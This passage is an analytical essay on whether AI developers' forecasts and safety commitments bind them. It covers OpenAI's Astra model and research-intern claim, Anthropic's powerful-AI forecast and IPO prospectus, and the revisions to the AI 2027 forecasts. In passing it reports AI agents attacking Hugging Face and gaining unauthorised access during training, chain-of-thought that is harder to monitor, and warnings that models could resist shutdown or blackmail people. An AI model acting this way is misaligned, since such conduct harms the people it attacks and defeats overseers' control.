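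Critics had anticipated this problem. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the new version, objected that OpenAI hadn't stated any level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The post also said that OpenAI had yet to work out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, had taken Critical to mean "do not train further", and ideally a return to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI's response to Astra was far milder, although he was describing his own understanding of the danger scale, not a rule that OpenAI had adopted.

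Both posts came out more than a year before Astra, so they are evidence about the standard, not about the safeguards OpenAI built. In the company's own tests, Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts, was substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models, as InfoQ notes. This is a more direct reason for doubt, because OpenAI had said on 7 August that its monitors would read that reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI also had detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and investigators that examine what it does with its tools, so the monitoring could still work.

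Outside testers examined parts of the evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception. The institute also tested how well people could monitor Astra. But it was OpenAI's leadership that decided the safeguards met the framework.

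### A model held back

OpenAI has since shown more restraint than its Critical designation required. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI said it had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

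The company presented these changes as its response to Hugging Face, not to any forecast. It had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a competitive disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links that pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent got access to a public chatbot during a training task. So the warnings about what its systems might do had led OpenAI to restrict how it released them, but it held back a whole model only after its systems had escaped its control.

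At the end of November, Altman and Brockman proposed that all developers adopt shared capability thresholds and prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which had become harder with Astra. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Common thresholds would make it harder for a company to redefine a level when its own model approached it. But OpenAI didn't say how anyone would enforce them, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores as a first step, but outsiders can't verify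 them because the company calculated them with internal code.

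## Announced dates for automated AI research

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 it said it had reached the first goal. OpenAI had chosen the date, built the system and judged the result. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, had no such control when they forecast dates for similar events. They published their scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025 and have changed their forecasts several times since.

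### OpenAI's research intern

Altman gave the dates on a livestream on 28 October 2025 and repeated them the next day in a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduced in *automated research*. He wrote that OpenAI had "set internal goals" of having the intern "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (the chips that train and run AI models) and later "a true automated AI researcher". Harvey (2025) explained in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that the later system would carry out research projects from start to finish. Altman warned that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal", but thought the public should know about it because the effects could be large.

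These dates were hedged targets, but they named a month, which Altman hadn't done for AGI. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman had called the September date only "plausible" on the livestream, but The Information reported it as a "very specific prediction" by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. If no intern had appeared, OpenAI would have missed a goal by Altman's account, but made a wrong prediction by The Information's.

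Altman's post didn't define an intern. By March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) was describing an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days. When OpenAI claimed success in *Research acceleration* (2026), it defined the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The "few days" standard had therefore appeared before the deadline. But the definition now included human direction and no longer mentioned hundreds of thousands of GPUs. It also set no required success rate, so a system that completed only one such task in ten would meet it.

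OpenAI claimed to have reached the goal "according to our measurements", and it called those measurements preliminary. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and it excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so the success rate without help was less than half the overall rate for those tasks. OpenAI found that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so the share needing help was probably higher for the multi-day tasks in the definition.

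The tasks weren't a random sample of research either, since researchers presumably delegate what they expect an agent to manage. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose which ideas to pursue. OpenAI's claim could still be true, since an intern needs supervision too, but it depends heavily on how much help an intern may have.

### Did the date change anything?

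The announcement probably had little effect on OpenAI's resources. Altman called the dates internal goals, so the company was presumably working towards them before it published them. *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2025) reported the dates alongside a plan for $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure, and a company planning on that scale had good reason to automate research whether or not it announced a date. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. But AI use had also spread quickly at Anthropic, which wasn't working to OpenAI's date. In surveys that Kokotajlo and his colleagues cite in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times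 in seven months.

The date may have had more influence on what OpenAI counted as success and when it announced that success. The managers in Kasznik's study moved their reported earnings towards their forecasts, and OpenAI could have chosen a standard that its agents already met. There is some evidence against this. In July The Information reported that Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. He said this two months before the deadline, when OpenAI had less reason to loosen its standard. But he was speaking at OpenAI's conference booth, and preferring the model to an intern for most tasks doesn't show that it could do several days' work.

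Three kinds of internal record would help separate these effects:

- Monthly allocations of chips and staff, from before and after October 2025, could show whether publishing the date moved any resources.
- A dated test with a pass mark, written before the livestream, could show whether OpenAI later changed the definition.
- Monthly scores on that test could show when the agents passed. If they passed in June, OpenAI waited for its deadline to say so, and if they passed only in November, it declared success early.

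OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face interrupted its research shortly before the deadline. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply after the company shut down a training service on 20 July. When it restricted work with Astra in August, it moved most of the computing to other models. In the following week the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that the other models had been using about 2.9 times as much computing as Astra (0.85 × 59.2 / 17.2), so the total fell by only about 2%. The July shutdown is therefore better evidence than the August restrictions that OpenAI would let security disrupt its research schedule.

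The March 2028 goal could put OpenAI under greater pressure. The company says it will slow or stop development if it can't make its systems safe enough, and admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full automation safely. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that OpenAI declared the intern a success. If OpenAI misses the 2028 date because it slowed down for safety, it will have kept its promise to do so.

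### Anthropic's date for "powerful AI"

In March 2025, when the White House was asking for advice on a national AI plan, Anthropic gave the US government a forecast date for "powerful AI". It defined this as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use a computer as a person does, can work alone for days or weeks, and can control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

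In its formal submission, dated 6 March, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a news post about the submission, Anthropic wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The submission gave an early possible date, while the post gave an expected date that excluded most of 2027. Anthropic also wrote in the submission, without qualification, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. If powerful AI arrives in mid-2028, the forecast in the post will have been wrong and the one about the Administration will have been right. The statement that it "could emerge" earlier will have been too weak to count as right or wrong.

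Anthropic hasn't publicly revised the forecast, and the post still had the same wording in late November 2026. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that something like the forecast was still the company's view, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. In October 2026 the company called it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, a narrower and more weakly worded claim.

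In a post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed counting the forecast as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research, remote scientific work in most fields, or the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. In late 2025 the post's author put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because progress would have to be much faster than existing trends. He assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and asked the forecast's proponents to admit it if they were wrong.

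He also worked out that, if Anthropic was right, AI would make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September. Anthropic's employees had estimated a fourfold speed-up in coding by April, which would put progress ahead of the forecast. In August, however, Kokotajlo estimated that AI had only doubled coding speed at the leading companies, which would put progress well behind it.

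Anthropic used the forecast to ask the government to act quickly. It wanted more government capacity to test models for national security risks, tighter chip export controls, closer cooperation between AI companies and intelligence agencies, wider use of AI in government, and better data on AI's economic effects. It also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, enough for ten computing clusters of the size it expected one frontier model to need. Several of these measures would help Anthropic's business, and few would restrain the company. The main exception was its view that the government should require developers like Anthropic to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them.

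Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the resulting plan's recommendations reflected its submission, particularly on infrastructure, federal adoption and safety testing. The government may have wanted data centres anyway. Anthropic kept pressing for strict export controls and transparency standards. The submission did not commit the company to act differently if powerful AI arrived when predicted, or to withdraw its requests if it didn't.

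### AI 2027 and its revised dates

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and soon has AI far beyond human ability. Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's pace was similar to his co-author Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think an event has a 50% chance of happening. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was later. The year in the title was the one they thought most likely, which can be earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates.

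They now forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, which they define as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone is slightly weaker than the "superhuman coder" they forecast in April 2025, for which Lifland's median was 2030.

| Update | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons |
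|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 | a new model in which early automation speeds up research less |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | faster progress on coding tasks; Kokotajlo also required less of an automated coder |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier | new methods based on coding speed and revenue |

The December change came mostly from correcting the model. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) compares the old and new versions using Lifland's estimates and finds that the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. It attributes about two of the five years to a smaller effect from early automation, and about one year each to new parameter estimates, slower growth in computing and staff, and the need for computing to run experiments. Part of the change came from fixing a bug. Lifland's own forecast moved less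 because he had never fully trusted the old model.

In April they moved the dates earlier. METR measures progress by the length of tasks that AI can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how quickly that length doubles from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length that an automated coder must manage with 80% reliability from three years to one, because he was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Going from one year to three takes log₂(3) = 1.58 doublings. At four months each, the lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by about six months, out of a total change of roughly a year and a half. (Their April post gives Lifland's earlier median as early 2032, although in December he had written mid-2032.)

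The August method is simple enough to work by hand. Let U be how many times as fast programmers work with AI, so that U − 1 is the gain. If the gain keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until an automated coder arrives is

doubling time × log₂[(U at automated coder − 1) / (U today − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated that U was 2, that an automated coder would correspond to 20, and that the gain doubles every five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19) = 21 months, or about May 2028. Using the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's employees reported in April, and the 3.5-month doubling time that Kokotajlo and his colleagues derived from the surveys, instead gives 3.5 × log₂(19/3) = 9 months from April, or early 2027. So an outsider and a developer's staff can get dates more than a year apart from the same formula. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think the employees probably overestimate their gains. Even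 if the employees are right, the early 2027 date is for an automated coder, which is a much lower bar than Anthropic's powerful AI.

They also grade the original scenario. In April they judged that events were moving at about 65% of its pace, and in August at roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They thought its account of early 2026, when AI takes over much of the coding, had been very accurate. They acknowledged that China had not yet merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and that the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario's OpenBrain. Their biggest numerical error was expecting AI to become much more prominent in public opinion than it did. They left some old predictions out of the August comparison, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, so its percentages don't cover the whole scenario.

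### Nordhaus's test

In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to check a series of forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. He argued that a forecast should contain everything the forecaster knows at the time, so only news should change it, and nobody can predict which way news will move it. If a forecaster's date has just moved later, the next revision should be no more likely to move it later again. Someone whose evidence already points to 2030 but who announces 2028, then 2029, then 2030 fails the test, because they are moving away from the old date in small steps.

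Nordhaus applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had found a similar pattern in about 1,200 revisions, and thought it was consistent with forecasters disliking large, sudden changes. They also found that forecasters absorb new information slowly, which can produce the same pattern even if forecasters aren't attached to their old numbers.

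There are too few median forecasts of when an automated coder will arrive to support a test. Kokotajlo has a longer record for AGI, by which he means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists his medians up to January 2026, and the April update moved them about 1.5 years earlier. In the table, a year without a month means the middle of that year, following the project's convention.

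| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Revision in years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | |
| February 2025 | 2028 | +1.0 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | +1.5 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | +0.5 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | +0.45 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | −1.5 |

To run the test, multiply each revision by the next one and add the results:

(1.0 × 1.5) + (1.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.45) + (0.45 × −1.5) = 1.8.

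A positive total means that successive revisions tended to go the same way. Scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the total gives a correlation of 0.42. But with only four pairs the standard error is about 0.5, so chance could easily produce this result. If the true correlation were 0.42, it would take about 23 pairs to show that it wasn't zero. Collecting that many would take nearly six years of quarterly updates, longer than Kokotajlo thinks AGI will probably take. The correlation also drops to 0.07 if his April 2025 statement, which repeated his 2028 median, is counted as a revision of zero.

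Median dates for an event that hasn't happened can also move later for an innocent reason. Suppose a forecaster always thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI in the coming year. The median is then about 6.6 years away, so it moves a year later with every year that AGI doesn't arrive. The test would work better on the probability of AGI by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, which should change only with the evidence.

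Kokotajlo's own words are more revealing than the correlation. On 30 December 2025 he wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and would return to it in "a month or three". He added, "I currently expect this update to be towards somewhat shorter timelines". By Nordhaus's standard, he should have moved his median that day. His next revision moved the date a year and a half earlier, though much of the evidence he cited for it had appeared after he wrote this.

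### Updating or escaping

Frequent revision can be a sign of honesty, but it can also stop anyone from holding a forecaster to a date. Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their dates in both directions, given reasons, left their old numbers public and admitted embarrassing errors. In April 2026 they moved back towards earlier dates, which they would have had little reason to do if they were only trying to avoid being wrong, since earlier dates can be checked sooner.

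The December update also drew misleading press coverage. Newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast of humanity's destruction, and several compared the year he and his colleagues had once thought most likely with a new median, which exaggerated the change. Kokotajlo and his colleagues complained to each publication. According to a comment in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), only one replied, and it denied any error. Forecasters who expect such coverage have a reason to revise less often or in smaller steps.

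Changes of definition are a better reason for suspicion than changes of date. Since *AI 2027* came out, its authors have switched to a weaker coding milestone, and Kokotajlo has lowered the task length it requires. In August they announced that their forecasts would now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Such forecasts help people decide whether to slow AI down, but if governments or companies do slow it down, a missed date will no longer count against the forecast. Each change has a sensible explanation, and they disclosed all of them, but together the changes make it harder to say what would prove the forecasts wrong.

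On balance, the record looks much more like honest updating. Publishing *AI 2027* seems to have influenced what its authors did next, since they keep grading a scenario they could have dropped. Anthropic has left its date unchanged for more than 18 months, which could reflect confidence or just a web page that nobody has revisited. Outsiders can learn more about Kokotajlo's beliefs from his six medians than about Anthropic's from its single date.

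## Anthropic's share prospectus and its chief executive's warnings

News reports often give Dario Amodei's p(doom) as 10% to 25%. In October 2026 his company, Anthropic, published a prospectus, the document that tells investors about a company before it first sells them shares, and warned in it that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company can owe its shareholders billions of dollars over a misleading prospectus, whereas a podcast guest faces no legal penalty for a bad estimate. But the law mainly punishes companies for warning too little, so Anthropic could lower its legal risk by adding warnings without changing anything else it does.

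### What the 10% to 25% referred to

In 2023, on the podcast The Logan Bartlett Show, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at between 10% and 25%. His estimate combined model failures, misuse by people or states, and conflicts that AI might set off. At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the 10% to 25% range more narrowly, as Amodei's probability that AI "destroys humanity".

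A war that killed a tenth of the world's population would fit either description without destroying humanity. Someone could agree with Amodei's 25% and still put the chance of extinction at 2%. The two interviews also don't show that he became more pessimistic, since 25% was already the top of his earlier range.

### Does the belief oblige a developer to stop?

Many people think that anyone who believes this should stop building AI. The simplest argument is that nobody may expose everyone else to a large risk of death without their consent. Jacob Coxon appealed to that idea when he resigned from Anthropic and accused developers of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

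On this view it doesn't matter what rivals do, just as a drunk driver can't excuse himself by pointing to other drunk drivers. But the argument depends on the risk from the developer's own models, and Amodei's number covers every developer's. Suppose, for illustration, that the total is 25% and five developers are equally likely to cause the disaster, so each accounts for about 5%. No regulator would let a power station impose a risk like that on its neighbours, so the argument still holds. It would be weaker if nearly all the danger came from other developers, or if people would accept some risk in return for the benefits. Nobody has asked them, but many might think the risk worth taking if AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, as Amodei thinks it could.

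Amodei replied in November, in the second part of his essay on pacing, that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI. He argued that if Anthropic stopped, authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and the company would lose its influence over the rest of the industry, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when job candidates tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice.

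As in the first section, p is the probability of catastrophe if the company carries on and q is the probability if it stops. Executives who defend building AI usually claim that q is almost as high as p. Amodei makes the bolder claim that q is higher than p, because he thinks the overall risk can be lower with Anthropic than it would be "if we didn't exist". His 25% can't support that claim, since it is an estimate of p alone and he hasn't published an estimate of q. Anthropic's work would lower the risk by two percentage points if q were 27%, but raise it by two points if q were 23%.

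Anthropic has some influence over its rivals. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei promised in September to let independent evaluators into the company, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

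Amodei also admits that when Anthropic is ahead, it accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is drawing other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety. He considers even Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate", and adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei partly agrees, saying that a company that isn't leading has less influence on others but still has some. His argument therefore justifies Anthropic's existence better than it justifies building the most capable models.

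### Coxon and Hubinger

Individual employees face a version of the same choice. Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI, and told The Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes Coxon's resignation statement, in which he said that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. He was reporting their belief and gave no probability.

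Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10%, which he published in support of Coxon, covers the next ten years. If the risk is the same each year, a 10% chance over that period is about 1% a year, or roughly 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger could therefore hold his published view and still think extinction this decade is unlikely.

Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, and both choices are consistent with believing the danger is serious. Someone whose job is to make models safer can reasonably think that leaving would increase the risk. Coxon gave up his job about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, which is better evidence of sincerity than a risk estimate given on a podcast. But his warning didn't bind him to resign, because he published it as he left. His belief that the companies were being reckless explains both the warning and the resignation.

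### What Amodei promised in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September, a few days after Coxon's resignation, and gave two other reasons for writing it. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

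That window runs from March to September 2027. Amodei forecast only what the agents could be capable of, so he won't necessarily have been wrong if no such attack happens by then. Researchers could test the forecast by giving agents a simulated network to attack.

Anthropic's chief executive wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now, he argued, an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk" if researchers used it well. But he didn't say that Anthropic would delay on its own, and the company committed unconditionally to only one of the three steps in his plan.

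| Step | Who would have to act | What Anthropic promised to do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's | each leading developer | adopt it immediately |
| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress | companies in democracies, with government help | nothing |
| International coordination, including with authoritarian states | governments | nothing |

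By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that the evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. They could make it much harder for Anthropic to depart quietly from its policies. But he described their job as checking, reporting and helping to assess models, and gave them no power to stop a release.

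Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay. On 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading, it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* treats these dates as a sign that the slowdown didn't affect the products that earn money. The dates don't show that Amodei broke his word, because he had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and Opus 5.5 was presumably almost finished when the essay came out.

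A fairer test case is the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November to pretraining, the first stage of training Anthropic's next model. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus of 26 October, which said the decision had been made "recently". The decision could have come before or after the September essay, so it is unclear whether the delay passes even the first of the five tests, that the forecast came before the choice. The attack on Hugging Face is also a plausible cause of both the essay and the delay. It had worried Amodei enough to write the essay, and it could have led Anthropic to improve its security even if he had written nothing.

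Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training start. Embedded evaluators could check both if the company gave them the planning documents.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make the next generation more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait, of roughly 60 to 90 days, on all leading developers. Anthropic also says it will postpone pretraining again if its safeguards aren't good enough in January, but it will judge that itself.

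*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected to leaving such judgements to a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Trent thought Amodei's whole essay was marketing. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus, so it was certainly planning the sale when Amodei wrote. The shares rose about 7% on the day the delay became news, which suggests that investors didn't think the delay would cost the company much. But index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise.

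### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October as part of a Form S-1, which companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. The whole document is 335 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Its risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But the risk section from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, has 50,400 words, so length is a poor guide to how dangerous a company thinks its products are.

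Anthropic said that AI could pose existential risks if people misused or weaponised it, or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. It acknowledged that people at the company shared this concern. It also warned that models could "resist shutdown" and might blackmail people to keep themselves running. The passages that Nolan and CBS News quote contain no probability or date, so they are vaguer than what Amodei had said on a podcast. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

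Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was more prominent in the prospectus. Mowshowitz reads it as Anthropic's core business plan, and as something the company expects to lose to its rivals without. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that this process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Anthropic can still proceed carefully, but it will struggle to decide against recursive self-improvement after telling investors that its business depends on it.

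Anthropic also told investors that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and protect them properly, and that flaws could pass from one generation to the next. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company added in an amended filing that it hadn't always noticed promptly when development sped up. A doubling in the speed of progress can trigger extra obligations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the company was admitting that it might miss one of its own triggers. It said it didn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and was considering changing the policy to preserve human control.

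The company's computing contracts make a long pause much more expensive. By November it had promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Its October revenue was equivalent to about $81 billion a year, so if sales stayed at that level, the $70.7 billion would take about 87% of the year's revenue.

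Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that one set of Anthropic's contracts, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. That is about $4.3 billion over six weeks, but a delay that short would waste much less, because Anthropic can use idle training chips to serve customers. Over a two-year pause, rivals' newer models might take many of those customers, and Anthropic would still owe the monthly payments. Every contract of this kind therefore raises g, the gain from carrying on despite a warning.

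Anthropic also listed Amodei's reputation among its risks, so his public statements can matter to investors as well as voters. Outside shareholders who dislike a slowdown can't outvote him, because he and his six co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. But they can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money and pay its staff in stock.

Despite the warnings, Anthropic sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set a week earlier. CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026) reports that the SEC approved the registration on 18 November. Trading opened the next day at $111.50, valuing the company at around $2 trillion. OpenAI had also planned to go public in 2026, but Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had delayed the sale to deal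 with safety concerns.

### How securities law treats a forecast

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, was misleading about a material fact. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors don't have to prove that the company knew the statement was misleading. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't use this defense.

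In an invented example, Anthropic hides a serious safety failure, and its share price falls to $60 when the failure comes out. Investors who still hold shares from the offering could claim $23 a share (the $83 offering price minus $60), or about $22.5 billion across all 980 million shares. The company could reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall. The purchase price used to calculate damages is capped at the offering price, so someone who paid $111.50 on the first day would also get at most $23 a share.

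Forecasts and opinions are harder to challenge, since a sincere forecast isn't false just because it turns out wrong. In a 2015 case against the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can still be misleading if the company doesn't believe it or leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. If Anthropic wrote that it believed its safeguards would keep pace with its models, while its own tests suggested the opposite, investors would have grounds to sue.

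In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that protects a company's forecast from investor lawsuits if it comes with meaningful warnings or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, so the safe harbour didn't cover the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus. Courts have a similar doctrine that does apply to new offerings, under which specific warnings can defeat a claim about the forecast they accompany. Warnings therefore still had legal value to Anthropic.

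Amodei's essays and interviews weren't part of the registration statement. Investors suing over them would mostly have to rely on the general rule against securities fraud, which requires proof that the speaker knew a statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. The same prediction therefore carries more legal risk in a prospectus than in an essay or interview, which may help explain why Anthropic gave investors no p(doom).

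### Whether disclosure restrains conduct

The State of AI argues that talking about existential risk used to do Anthropic very little harm and even helped its brand, whereas a risk factor in a prospectus is a statement made under liability. That liability gives the company a strong reason to disclose a danger but hardly any reason to reduce it. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 5% chance that the safeguards on its next model will fail and halve its share price. If it releases the model without disclosing the risk and the safeguards fail, it may owe investors billions. If it discloses the risk first, it will probably owe them nothing for the same failure. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks when they go public.

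Factual statements are a better constraint than forecasts. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scathing about the delay to pretraining, argues that Anthropic did change something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A company can also mislead investors by calling something a possibility when it has already happened. A federal appeals court let investors pursue such claims against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023. Anthropic therefore has a legal reason to find out whether its research has already accelerated past its threshold before it tells investors that this may happen soon. That could improve its measurements even if it never slows the development of a model.

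Hubinger's estimate may also have affected what Anthropic disclosed. Once the head of its Alignment Science team had publicly put the chance of extinction above 10%, the company's lawyers could hardly leave such fears out of the prospectus. Researchers may be able to check this, because the SEC expects a company that submits drafts confidentially to make them public at least 15 days before it starts marketing its shares. If the acknowledgement that people inside Anthropic shared these concerns appears in the October version but not the June one, that would be good evidence that Anthropic added it because of the September statements.

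The warnings could eventually restrain Anthropic through lawsuits by people other than its shareholders. If someone used Claude in a catastrophic attack, the victims could cite the prospectus as proof that the company had foreseen the danger. Amodei wants to preserve this liability, and argues that a company should have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness even if it followed every AI regulation. But Anthropic also told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company can't pay more than it has, so once the possible damage exceeds that amount, a larger disaster wouldn't increase what it could lose in court.

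## Laws that require developers to forecast and to keep to what they publish

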